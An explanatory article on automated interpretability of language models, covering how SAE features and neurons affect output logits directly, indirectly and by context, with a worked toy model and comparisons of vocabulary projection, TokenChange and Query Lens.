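# Describing neural network components whose output effects are weak, indirect or context-dependent

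## Direct, indirect and context-dependent effects on a model's output

A language model is a neural network that takes text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Interpretability research tries to explain how the network arrives at those scores. In one branch of this research, small components of the network are described one at a time, each with a short description in ordinary words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives "plants" and "the first word in a sentence" as examples. There can be millions of components, so another language model usually writes the descriptions. This practice is called automated interpretability.

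Researchers can base a description of a component on the texts that activate it or on how it changes the model's predictions. Evidence about its effect on predictions matters most to anyone who hopes to change the model's behaviour through the component. This evidence is hard to get for many components because their effect on the output is weak, passes through other parts of the network, or depends on the surrounding text. The reasons lie in how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes its output scores.

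### The residual stream and the unembedding

For each token in the text, a transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, from its first layer to its last. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

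The model has two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions through parallel units called attention heads. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. With x for the final vector and U for the unembedding:

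x = embedding + the sum of all attention outputs and MLP outputs

logits = norm(x) · U

The logits are the scores that a standard function turns into probabilities. Because x is a sum, each of its terms contributes separately to every logit if the rescaling factor is held fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for this contribution, direct logit attribution, which multiplies the vector that the component writes by the token's unembedding column.

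The rescaling step makes the plain multiplication slightly inexact, since changing one term also changes the factor that divides all the others. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) avoids this problem by altering only the path from a component to the logits and comparing the normalised logits before and after. Its results agreed with those of the plain multiplication. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the omission as an approximation. In the recent models it covers, the neglected term acts much like a uniform rescaling, which would not change the order of the tokens.

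A component can also write to parts of the residual stream that the unembedding hardly reads, in which case its output barely changes any logit directly. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings of large models occupy a fairly small fraction of these dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers.

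### Neurons, features and descriptions

The most obvious component to describe is a neuron, a single unit in an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons turned out to be hard to describe because single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts that researchers found this in both artificial networks and brains.

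The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites a stream vector h as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026), each feature i has a reading direction kᵢ and a writing direction vᵢ. The SAE computes an activation aᵢ = f(h · kᵢ), where f sets most of the activations to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The dictionary has many more features than the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, and one SAE that *Query Lens* uses with it has about 32,000 features.

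These features are generally easier to interpret than neurons, but their sum does not reproduce the stream exactly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an experiment in which researchers put an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. It is also unclear how closely the features match the steps a model actually computes with. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2026; first circulated in 2024), which reports features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, names the lack of rigorous methods for checking this as a significant limitation. An accurate description of a feature can therefore leave out part of what the model does.

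A description of a feature can cover what activates it, what effect it has when active, or both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of a feature that was active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but that brought the concept of war into the model's output when amplified. Each description is accurate, but it takes both to identify the feature, which promotes war in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat both neurons and SAE features as directions with an activation value, and the same arguments about effects apply to both.

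Two methods for describing a feature's effect on the model's output take little compute and recur in the literature. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's vector by the unembedding and lists the top and bottom tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

A feature can affect the output directly, when its vector stays unchanged in the residual stream until the unembedding, or indirectly, when later layers read the vector and change what they write. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from causal theory to separate these effects. Let Z be the component, z its natural value on some prompt, z′ a value that the experimenter imposes, M everything else in the network that could carry the change, and Y the logit of interest.

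- Total effect: Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z). Change the component, let every later layer recompute, and see how far the logit moves.
- Direct effect: Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z), where m is the set of values that M had on the unaltered prompt. Change the component and freeze everything else.
- Indirect effect: Y(Z = z, M = m′) − Y(Z = z), where m′ is the set of values that M takes when Z is z′. Leave the component alone and give everything else the values it would have had after the change.

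The total, direct and indirect effects are each defined for a single prompt. Since the logits are a sum when the rescaling factor is fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If z′ is zero, these formulas give a helpful component a negative effect, because removing it lowers the logit. It is often easier to reverse the sign and describe what the component contributed.

A feature's direct effect also depends on its position. The unembedding reads the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction, and only attention heads can move information between positions. A feature active on an earlier word therefore has no direct effect on that prediction, whatever its vector.

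The indirect share of a component's total effect depends heavily on its depth. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, one at a time, from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while nearly all of the last layers' effect was direct. Whole layers are much coarser than single features, but the same explanation applies to both, because many later layers can read what an early layer or feature produces.

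A component's direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, found that total effects were only loosely correlated with direct effects, and that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The paper notes that an indirect effect could in principle cancel the direct effect entirely or give the total effect the opposite sign. In the latter case, describing a feature by the tokens it directly promotes could get its overall effect backwards.

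### Ablation, steering and gradients

Ablation removes a component and measures what changes. For an SAE feature, this usually means setting its activation to zero, which removes its vector from the residual stream, and running the rest of the model as normal. Some researchers instead substitute a value from another prompt; McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts. In both cases the later layers recompute, so ablation measures the component's total effect at the strength it had in the original run.

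In steering, the experimenter clamps the activation to a chosen value, often far above anything it reaches in ordinary text, and looks at the altered logits or the text that the model then writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it is difficult to find a level that has an effect without wrecking the output. They run each prompt at several levels, which they set based on how far the model's next-token probabilities move.

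Both methods need a separate run of the model for each component, which takes a lot of compute when a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries. A single backward pass instead gives the gradient for every feature at once. The gradient is the rate at which a logit changes with a tiny change in the feature's activation, and it includes indirect as well as direct effects because the chain rule carries it through every later layer. Multiplying a feature's activation by its gradient estimates the effect of ablating it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that approximations like this work well in practice, but that first-order estimates are sometimes poor. The estimate is exact if the logit responds linearly to the feature, and can be badly off if the response is nonlinear between the feature's current activation and zero.

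### Three difficulties that look alike

Calling a feature "weak" because a method returns unrelated tokens for it, or shows no clear change, lumps together at least three different situations.

Removing a feature may barely change the logits, either because the feature does little or because other components can produce the same effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how GPT-2 Small works out which of two names should end a sentence, and measures success by the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Removing the first MLP layer reversed this gap. Removing any one of the other MLP layers made little difference, but removing all of them together changed the gap to −1.1, about as bad as removing the first. McGrath and colleagues found that after they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the lost effect.

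A feature may also have a large effect that passes through later layers. Ablation easily detects this effect, but a method that uses only the feature's own vector does not. The tokens that such a method lists reflect the feature's direct path to the output, which carries little of the effect.

A feature's effect may also differ between contexts. It may promote one token in one context and a different token in another, and each effect may be strong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few of the features shifted the logits in one consistent direction.

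Indirect and context-dependent effects tend to occur in the same features, which helps explain why people confuse them. A feature's direct effect cannot vary much in kind, because the feature's vector and the unembedding are both fixed. A stronger activation multiplies all the direct contributions by the same number without reordering them. If a feature promotes different tokens in different contexts, later layers must be responsible. Lee and colleagues estimated how much a feature's effect on the final stream vector varies across contexts in Gemma-3-1B, a model with 26 layers. On their scale, 0 means no variation and values near 1 mean strong variation. The value was 0.20 for features at layer 22 and 0.89 for features at layer 7.

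An indirect effect can still be the same in every context, however. If a later neuron responded only to a given feature, it would pass on the same effect every time. Describing that feature would require a method that follows its effect through the later layers, but one description would cover all contexts. A feature whose effect varies with context may have no single description, however good the measurement.

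### A toy model

A model small enough to work through by hand can show the difficulties together. Its residual stream has five slots, A, B, F, C and D, each holding one number. A real stream stores information along directions that need not line up with single slots, but the arithmetic is the same. The unembedding reads only A and B, which hold the logits of two different tokens. When the feature under study is active, it writes 1 into F. Other components write facts about the context into C and D, each as a 0 or 1.

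For example, suppose F represents an open bracket, C represents that the text is computer code, and D represents that it is ordinary prose. Token A is a closing bracket followed by a semicolon, and token B is a closing bracket followed by a full stop.

Two neurons in a later layer read these slots:

neuron 1 computes ReLU(F + C − 1.5) and writes 4 times the result into A

neuron 2 computes ReLU(F + D − 1.5) and writes 4 times the result into B

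At ordinary input strengths, each neuron activates only when both of its inputs are present. With F and C both at 1, neuron 1 gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. With only one of them present, the sum is −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero.

The direct effect of the feature is 0. With both neurons frozen, removing the 1 from F changes neither A nor B, because the unembedding does not read F. This holds in every context and at every feature strength. Vocabulary projection measures only the direct effect, so it gives both tokens a score of zero.

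When the feature occurs in a piece of code, with C = 1 and D = 0, neuron 1 computes 0.5 and writes 2 into A, while neuron 2 stays at zero. Ablating the feature makes neuron 1 drop to zero too, so A falls from 2 to 0. The feature therefore contributes 2 to A and nothing to B, and its effect is entirely indirect.

For the same prompt, activation times gradient gives an estimate of 4, twice the effect found by ablation. Neuron 1 is above its threshold, so a small increase in F raises A by 4 times as much. Multiplying this gradient of 4 by the activation of 1 gives the estimate. The two results differ because of the bend in the ReLU. As F falls from 1, A falls at rate 4 only until F reaches 0.5, and then stops falling. Lee and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. Ablation measures along a secant of the curve, between the natural activation and zero, while the gradient is the tangent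 at the natural activation. Both results are correct, but the gradient reflects the effect of changing the feature slightly, and ablation measures the effect of removing it.

In prose, where C = 0 and D = 1, the feature instead contributes 2 to B and nothing to A. Averaging the ablation results over the two contexts makes the feature appear to add 1 to each token, which it does in neither context. The average also depends on the choice of prompts. If nine in ten prompts were code, it would be 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If code and prose each made up one prompt in a hundred, and the rest were neither, both averages would be 0.02, and the feature's rare effect would look like a weak one.

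In the remaining context, C = D = 0, and the text is neither code nor prose. Both neurons compute −0.5 before the ReLU, so ablation and the gradient both show no effect from the feature. Steering the feature to 5 makes each neuron compute 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and write 14 into its slot, so both tokens gain 14. This happens because F is now large enough to push both neurons over their thresholds even when C and D are zero.

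| Context | Direct effect | Ablation | Activation × gradient | Steering to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, D = 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 2, B 0 | A 4, B 0 | A +16, B +14 |
| C = 0, D = 1 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 2 | A 0, B 4 | A +14, B +16 |
| C = 0, D = 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A +14, B +14 |

The ablation column shows what the feature contributed at its natural strength, and the steering column shows the change from the unsteered model. Strong steering nearly eliminates the dependence on context. In code, the feature raises only A at its natural strength, but at a steering strength of 5 it raises A by 16 and B by 14. In prose, the same steering raises A by 14 and B by 16. Someone who saw only the steering results would conclude that the feature promotes both closing tokens everywhere, which is true of the steered model.

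A person who could see the whole circuit would probably write "after an open bracket, closes it in the style of the surrounding text". That description isn't in any entry in the table, and a writer who has only the output measurements must start from those entries. For token A alone, the values are 0, 2, 4, 14 and 16, and averaging over code and prose gives another value, 1. The writer has to decide which of these numbers to include in the description.

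## What vocabulary projection and amplification miss, layer by layer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed using vocabulary projection (which they call VocabProj) and TokenChange to write descriptions automatically. Each method produces a list of tokens, which they give to an explainer, the language model that writes the description. In the toy model, VocabProj corresponds to the column of zeros and TokenChange to the steering column, so neither list would lead to the right description. How much the two methods miss in a real model depends heavily on the feature's layer.

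### How the two methods build their lists

VocabProj applies the model's final rescaling and the unembedding to the feature's vector v:

w = norm(v) · U

The result w has one score for each vocabulary token. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. For an SAE feature, v is the writing direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the reading direction, and the embedding matrix in place of the unembedding, but these gave worse descriptions in small trials.

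The formula treats v as the whole final vector, so the list reflects only the feature's direct effect. VocabProj also returns a list for every feature, even those with almost no direct effect, because the rescaling brings all vectors to the same size and there are always 50 top-ranked tokens. If v has little effect through the unembedding, those tokens are close to noise, but the explainer still has to describe them.

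TokenChange instead runs the model, so it includes the feature's indirect effects through later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and record the logits at every position. They then clamp the feature to a high activation, run the prompts again, and average the change in each token's logit over all prompts and positions. The explainer receives the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

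TokenChange's weakness is its choice of contexts. The prompts contain 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, and a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of firing on none of them. In that case, TokenChange measures the feature's effect only at positions where it would not have been active, as in the third row of the toy model's table. Averaging also loses information, because it makes a rare effect look like a weak one, as in the toy model, and cancels effects that have opposite signs in different contexts.

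Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that the two methods often lead to similar descriptions, which is a little surprising because only TokenChange includes the later layers. The high clamp may be part of the reason. Each layer of a transformer rescales the stream before processing it, which limits how much the layer can add in response to a very strong feature. The feature's own contribution grows in proportion to the clamp, so at a high enough setting it dominates the final vector, and the logits approach the VocabProj scores. It is unclear how close the settings that people use come to this limit.

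Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj and TokenChange need at least a hundred times less computation than MaxAct. In MaxAct, the usual method, the explainer reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

### Matching descriptions to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description against a feature's effect by steering the feature and checking whether a judge model, GPT-4o mini, can recognise the result. The steered model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens at each of four clamping values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts. They do the same for two other randomly chosen features. The judge then reads the description and the three sets of texts and picks the set that fits, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

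Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose the clamping values by how much the model's predictions change, so they amplify a feature with little natural effect until its effect shows.

They sampled 40 features per layer from each SAE, totaling 4,160 from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. They also tested 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four groups of SAE features, averaged over layers, with margins of error between 2 and 3 points.

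| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that descriptions based on outputs capture a feature's effect better than MaxAct descriptions. The Gemma-2 row clearly supports this, but the three methods perform equally well in GPT-2's residual stream, and only TokenChange outperforms MaxAct for Llama's MLP features.

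All of these scores are well below 100%. Suppose the judge recognises some descriptions and guesses at the rest. A score of 56.5% would mean it recognised about 35% of them, since a third of the remaining 65% would be lucky guesses. By the same calculation, it recognised only about 7% of the VocabProj descriptions for GPT-2's MLP features. A correct description can still fail, because a feature's effect may not show in such short texts. The judge is probably not the main problem, since it did better than three graduate students who did the same task for 100 features.

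VocabProj scored worst in the early layers and improved gradually with depth, as expected of a method that ignores all later processing. Scores reached about 66% for features from SAEs trained on the residual stream, but only 45 to 50% for features from SAEs trained on the output of a single MLP layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which may make its features harder to steer.

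Neither method can describe some features. A positional feature, for example, fires at a certain place in a text whatever the words are, which a list of tokens can't naturally express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues name positional features as a likely weak point. They also did not distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and those it suppresses, so a description that mentions war could belong to a feature that makes war a less likely topic. They call the test fairly noisy and found that the descriptions were sensitive to the wording of the explainer's instructions.

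### Coherent token lists in early layers

A study of the weights alone seems to contradict the poor result for early layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, projected the features of 100 residual-stream SAEs onto the vocabulary, one SAE for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used no prompts and no explainer. Instead they asked whether each feature's list of top tokens hangs together, using three measures:

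- Similar spelling. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity, which is 0.8 for "walk" and "walks". Liu and Deng average this over all pairs of the top ten tokens.
- Similar embeddings. This is the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) over the same pairs, using the model's own embeddings.
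- Concentration. Liu and Deng turn the scores of the top 100 tokens into probabilities pᵢ and compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 4.6 if the 100 tokens share it equally.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if it scores better than a cutoff on all three measures. Each cutoff is the median score at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of features pass, and Liu and Deng describe these as directly predicting output tokens.

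The figure of a quarter depends on the cutoffs. The next table shows the percentage of features that pass when the same procedure uses percentile cutoffs looser or stricter than the median.

| Cutoff | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 50.4 | 50.5 | 33.4 |
| 50th percentile (median) | 24.0 | 25.6 | 20.8 |
| 75th percentile | 9.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

The scores have no natural gap between semantic features and the rest, so any cutoff is a convention. The same percentile also gives a different entropy cutoff in each model. In Gemma-2-9B the cutoff is 0.55, about the entropy of a two-token distribution in which one token has three-quarters of the probability. In Llama it is 2.91, equivalent to an even spread over 18 tokens.

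The spelling measure gives "semantic" a narrower meaning than usual. A feature that promotes "red", "blue" and "green" has an obvious meaning but could easily fail because the words are spelled so differently. Liu and Deng checked their labels by having a language model judge whether each feature's top five tokens shared a meaning. The labels matched the model's judgments about 90% of the time or more, but the sample included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the borderline cases.

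Changing the cutoffs hardly affects the pattern across layers, though it affects the overall fraction much more. In both Gemma models, many early features pass (44% at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B), far fewer do in the middle layers, and the share rises again towards the end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj does badly on Gemma's early layers, which suggests that passing does not mean a feature directly predicts its top tokens.

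Almost none of Llama's early features pass, and the share climbs steadily to over 60% in the last layer. The low early share may be due to Llama's embeddings. Gemma-2 ties its embeddings, meaning that one matrix both turns tokens into vectors at the input and scores tokens at the output, while Llama-3.1-8B has a separate matrix for each job. In an early layer, the stream is still close to the current token's embedding, so a feature that represents this token will often have a vector much like that embedding. In Gemma, multiplying the vector by the unembedding compares it with the same embeddings again, so the token ranks first and the list would show what the feature detects. In Llama, the unembedding is a different matrix, so the match disappears.

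Liu and Deng tested this by comparing each feature's reading direction with the embedding matrix, which shows which tokens the feature is set up to detect. In Llama's first layers, a very high share of features now passed, but almost none did after the first third of the network.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report some evidence consistent with this. They also scored descriptions on how well the descriptions predict which texts activate a feature. In one trial, VocabProj descriptions passed this input test for 41% of features in Gemma-2 2B but only 14% in Llama-3.1 8B. Tied embeddings cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-2 small ties its embeddings like Gemma-2 2B, yet the descriptions passed for only 20% of its features.

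Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this more directly on "dead" features, which had never fired on a standard set of texts. They fed the model prompts made from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange listed for each feature, along with sentences based on the feature's descriptions. This activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features, but only 9% of the MLP ones. In 73% of the successful cases, one listed token after a start-of-text marker was enough. Chance may account for some of the successes, since they tried well over a thousand prompts per feature, but the output-based lists often included a token that could activate the feature.

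### Detecting a word and producing it

A feature can therefore project onto a token that it detects without making the model output that token. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure detection and output effect separately, using Gemma-2 and SAEs of the same family and size as Liu and Deng's. They project each feature onto the vocabulary and keep the top 20 tokens. They also collect 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature and record the token at which the activation peaks in each sentence. The input score is the fraction of these peak tokens that appear among the top 20.

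For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. Among the 20 listed tokens they find the one that the model now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the rank barely matters for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best listed token.

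One feature in layer 8 has a list of forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering has no clear effect on the text. Under strong steering, the model repeats the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". In contrast, a layer-22 feature with a list of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it makes the model write about hair.

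A description of the layer-8 feature based on VocabProj would mention the word "primary". This correctly describes the feature's input but not its output, since the feature makes the model more likely to produce what usually follows "primary". Later layers must supply "school", and the projection leaves out their contribution.

Arad and colleagues found the same division across 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In roughly the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern is reversed. Features in the layers between score low on both. This explains most of the apparent conflict over early layers. Gemma's early features have coherent lists because the lists show what the features detect, so VocabProj descriptions do badly when tested on what the features make the model write.

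A few features have high scores of both kinds, but steering even these often makes the model write a word that goes with the detected one. One feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its token list, and steering it produces "lenses". Steering another, which has "long" among its top tokens, produces "term". The output scores are high because "lenses" and "term" also appear further down the features' lists. An explainer that summarised the lists by their top tokens would miss these words.

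Early features still have some effect on the tokens they project onto. Liu and Deng ablated a sample of semantic features, each on the text that activates it most, and measured how far the logit of the feature's top token moved at the position where the feature peaked. The median change in Gemma-2-9B was 1.36 at layer 5, 0.82 at layer 20 and 7.13 at layer 40. For each feature, they also ablated a non-semantic one that had a vector of similar length and was active at the same position. This moved the same logits by about 0.04 or less at all three layers. The comparison may overstate the difference, because the semantic features were at their peak activation while the others only had to be active.

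A shift of 1.36 in a logit multiplies or divides the token's odds by about four. For a token with odds of one in a million, this makes no practical difference, and the overall next-token distribution moved about ten times less at layer 5 than at layer 40. Liu and Deng also report only the size of each change, not its direction. A second "primary" is unlikely right after the first, so a feature that detects the word could well help lower its logit. The description "promotes the word 'primary'" would then have the direction wrong. Liu and Deng ran this test on Llama only from layer 16 onwards, so there are no early-layer results from Llama to compare.

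The output score helps in choosing which features to steer. About 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled score below 0.01. Dropping these made concept-related words more frequent in steered text, and stricter cutoffs improved the results further, even among features from later layers. This evidence is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same projected list.

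AxBench, which compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept, is a more independent check. On Gemma-2-9B, selecting features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the SAE score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

### The middle layers

Features in the middle of the network are the hardest to describe. A low output score shows only that steering did not make the listed tokens likely. The "primary" feature has a low score but still changes the text, through a word that the score does not count. Middle-layer features could have large effects of this kind. Their input scores are also low, so their token lists are not much help in identifying what they detect. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles in the computation. Their measurements cover only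 residual-stream features in one model family. They also use only one neutral prompt, so a feature that affects the output only in a particular context would also score low.

Liu and Deng looked for another role for the roughly three-quarters of features that fail their semantic test. They multiplied each feature's vector by the matrices that determine which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Features that these matrices pick out strongly are most common in the middle layers, roughly where the semantic ones are scarcest. Such a feature can change the output by redirecting attention, even if no tokens in its own projection correspond to the result.

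Weights alone may be enough to describe context-independent features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that weight-based descriptions of these features matched or beat activation-based ones. It also introduces a separate circuit-based method for analysing how features activate.

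## Following a feature's effect through the later layers

Vocabulary projection leaves out the later layers. TokenChange includes them, but the experimenter has to choose a strength and force the feature to it. Other methods calculate how the later layers transform a feature's vector, then read the transformed vector as tokens. They should help most with features in the early and middle layers, because those features' effects pass through more layers before reaching the output.

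### One route, through attention

An early version of the idea came from work on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that learn to give an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. The image network is a transformer that splits a picture into patches and carries a residual stream for each patch. One extra position, the class token, collects information from the patches. A matrix P turns the class token's final vector into the output, much as the unembedding does in a language model.

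Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, set out to describe this network's neurons. The direct effects were of little use, because those of the MLP layers hardly differed from one image to the next. Ablating a neuron also revealed little, because other neurons encode the same concept and make up for the loss. (Gandelsman and colleagues call the result of ablation the indirect effect, but it is the total effect as defined earlier.)

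They decided to follow only the routes that run from the neuron through one later attention head to the output. Suppose the neuron has activation pᵢ at patch i and writes pᵢw into the stream. A later head h copies information from patch i to the class token with attention weight aₕᵢ, and multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix Wₕ. Summed over all patches and all heads in later layers, the neuron's second-order effect is

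φ = Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢ · aₕᵢ) (P Wₕ w)

The first bracket depends on the image, but the second depends only on the network's weights, so each head can contribute only a multiple of one fixed vector.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested second-order effects in a 12-layer version of CLIP by replacing each neuron's effect with its average over many images. The effects were largest in MLP layers 8 to 10, and each neuron's effect mattered for fewer than 2% of images. The replacement barely changed the model's accuracy at classifying photographs, unless it included the images on which the effect was largest. Later attention heads could have sent a neuron's signal in many directions, but approximating each neuron's effect with a single direction left the model's accuracy almost unchanged.

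In layer 9, a single direction explained 48% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effects but only 11% of the variance in its total effects. Replacing all the layer's second-order effects with their average cut accuracy to 29.6%. Accuracy was 52.3% under ordinary ablation, which lets the later layers compensate.

CLIP places texts in the same space as images, so Gandelsman and colleagues could write each neuron's direction as a sum of a few text vectors. One neuron's words included "snowy" and "frost", but also "closings" and "advent". Another neuron's words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". These descriptions leave out any effect that passes through a later MLP layer or through two or more later layers. The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing them.

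### All routes at once

Query Lens, the method of Lee and colleagues, covers all these routes in a language model by treating each later layer as linear for small changes. Suppose a feature's activation a rises by a tiny amount ε, so that the stream changes by εv, where v is the feature's writing direction. The next module, an attention or MLP layer, reads the stream and adds its output to it. If J is that module's Jacobian and I is the identity matrix, the change in the stream after the module is

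εv + Jεv = (I + J) εv

The first term is the original change, still in the stream, and the second is the module's response to it. Every later module acts in the same way on whatever change reaches it. With n later modules and the unembedding U, the rate at which the logits y change with the activation is

∂y/∂a = Uᵀ (I + Jₙ) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

For two later modules, the product multiplies out to v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v. These terms are the direct route, a route through each module alone, and a route through both. Each additional module doubles the number of routes, so a feature with ten layers (20 modules) above it has more than a million. Vocabulary projection keeps only the first term, which gives Uᵀv.

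The calculation takes little compute despite the number of routes. The program carries one vector u forward, starting from v, and replaces it with u + Ju at each module. Standard software can compute Ju without building the matrix J, so each feature takes about as much compute as one ordinary pass through the later layers.

The value variant of Query Lens ranks tokens by this derivative and lists the top 25 as the tokens the feature promotes. The key variant carries the feature's reading direction k back to the embeddings to find the tokens that would activate the feature. Since a token cannot change by a tiny amount, the key variant considers replacing the current token, with embedding eₓ, with a candidate t, with embedding eₜ. It scores each candidate by how well eₜ − eₓ, scaled to length 1, lines up with k after k has been carried back to the input. It takes the gradient of the feature's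 activation before the SAE's threshold, because the gradient after the threshold is zero whenever the feature is off.

For one layer-1 feature, vocabulary projection lists fragments such as "anwhile", "theless" and "pie". Query Lens instead lists "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which Lee and colleagues summarise as travel documentary filmmaking.

A Jacobian also depends on the stream vectors at which it is computed. Lee and colleagues get theirs by running the model on 1,024 × 32 tokens of The Pile, using the same sample for every feature. As with TokenChange, a rare feature is inactive at almost all of these positions, so its derivative mostly describes the effect of increasing it slightly where it would not normally be active.

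The choice of sample made little difference within The Pile. Lee and colleagues drew three samples for GPT-2 Small and compared the resulting lists. For an average feature, 89% of the tokens that appeared in at least one of the three value lists appeared in all three. Samples from one collection are alike, so this does not show how a different kind of text would affect the lists.

### How well the lists match steering

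Lee and colleagues tested residual-stream SAE features, 100 from every layer of GPT-2 Small and 100 from each of four layers in three newer models. They steered each feature on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. A method's output score is the percentage of these tokens that also appear in its own list of 25.

One baseline is the tuned lens, which multiplies a vector by a trained matrix and adds a trained constant before the unembedding. Each layer has its own matrix, trained so that the stream vectors at that layer give predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Another baseline, zero-out, ranks tokens by how much ablating the feature lowers their logits. The table gives average output scores, with the best of three clamp settings for TokenChange.

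| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 12.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Zero-out | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| TokenChange, best setting | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens, value variant | 15.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

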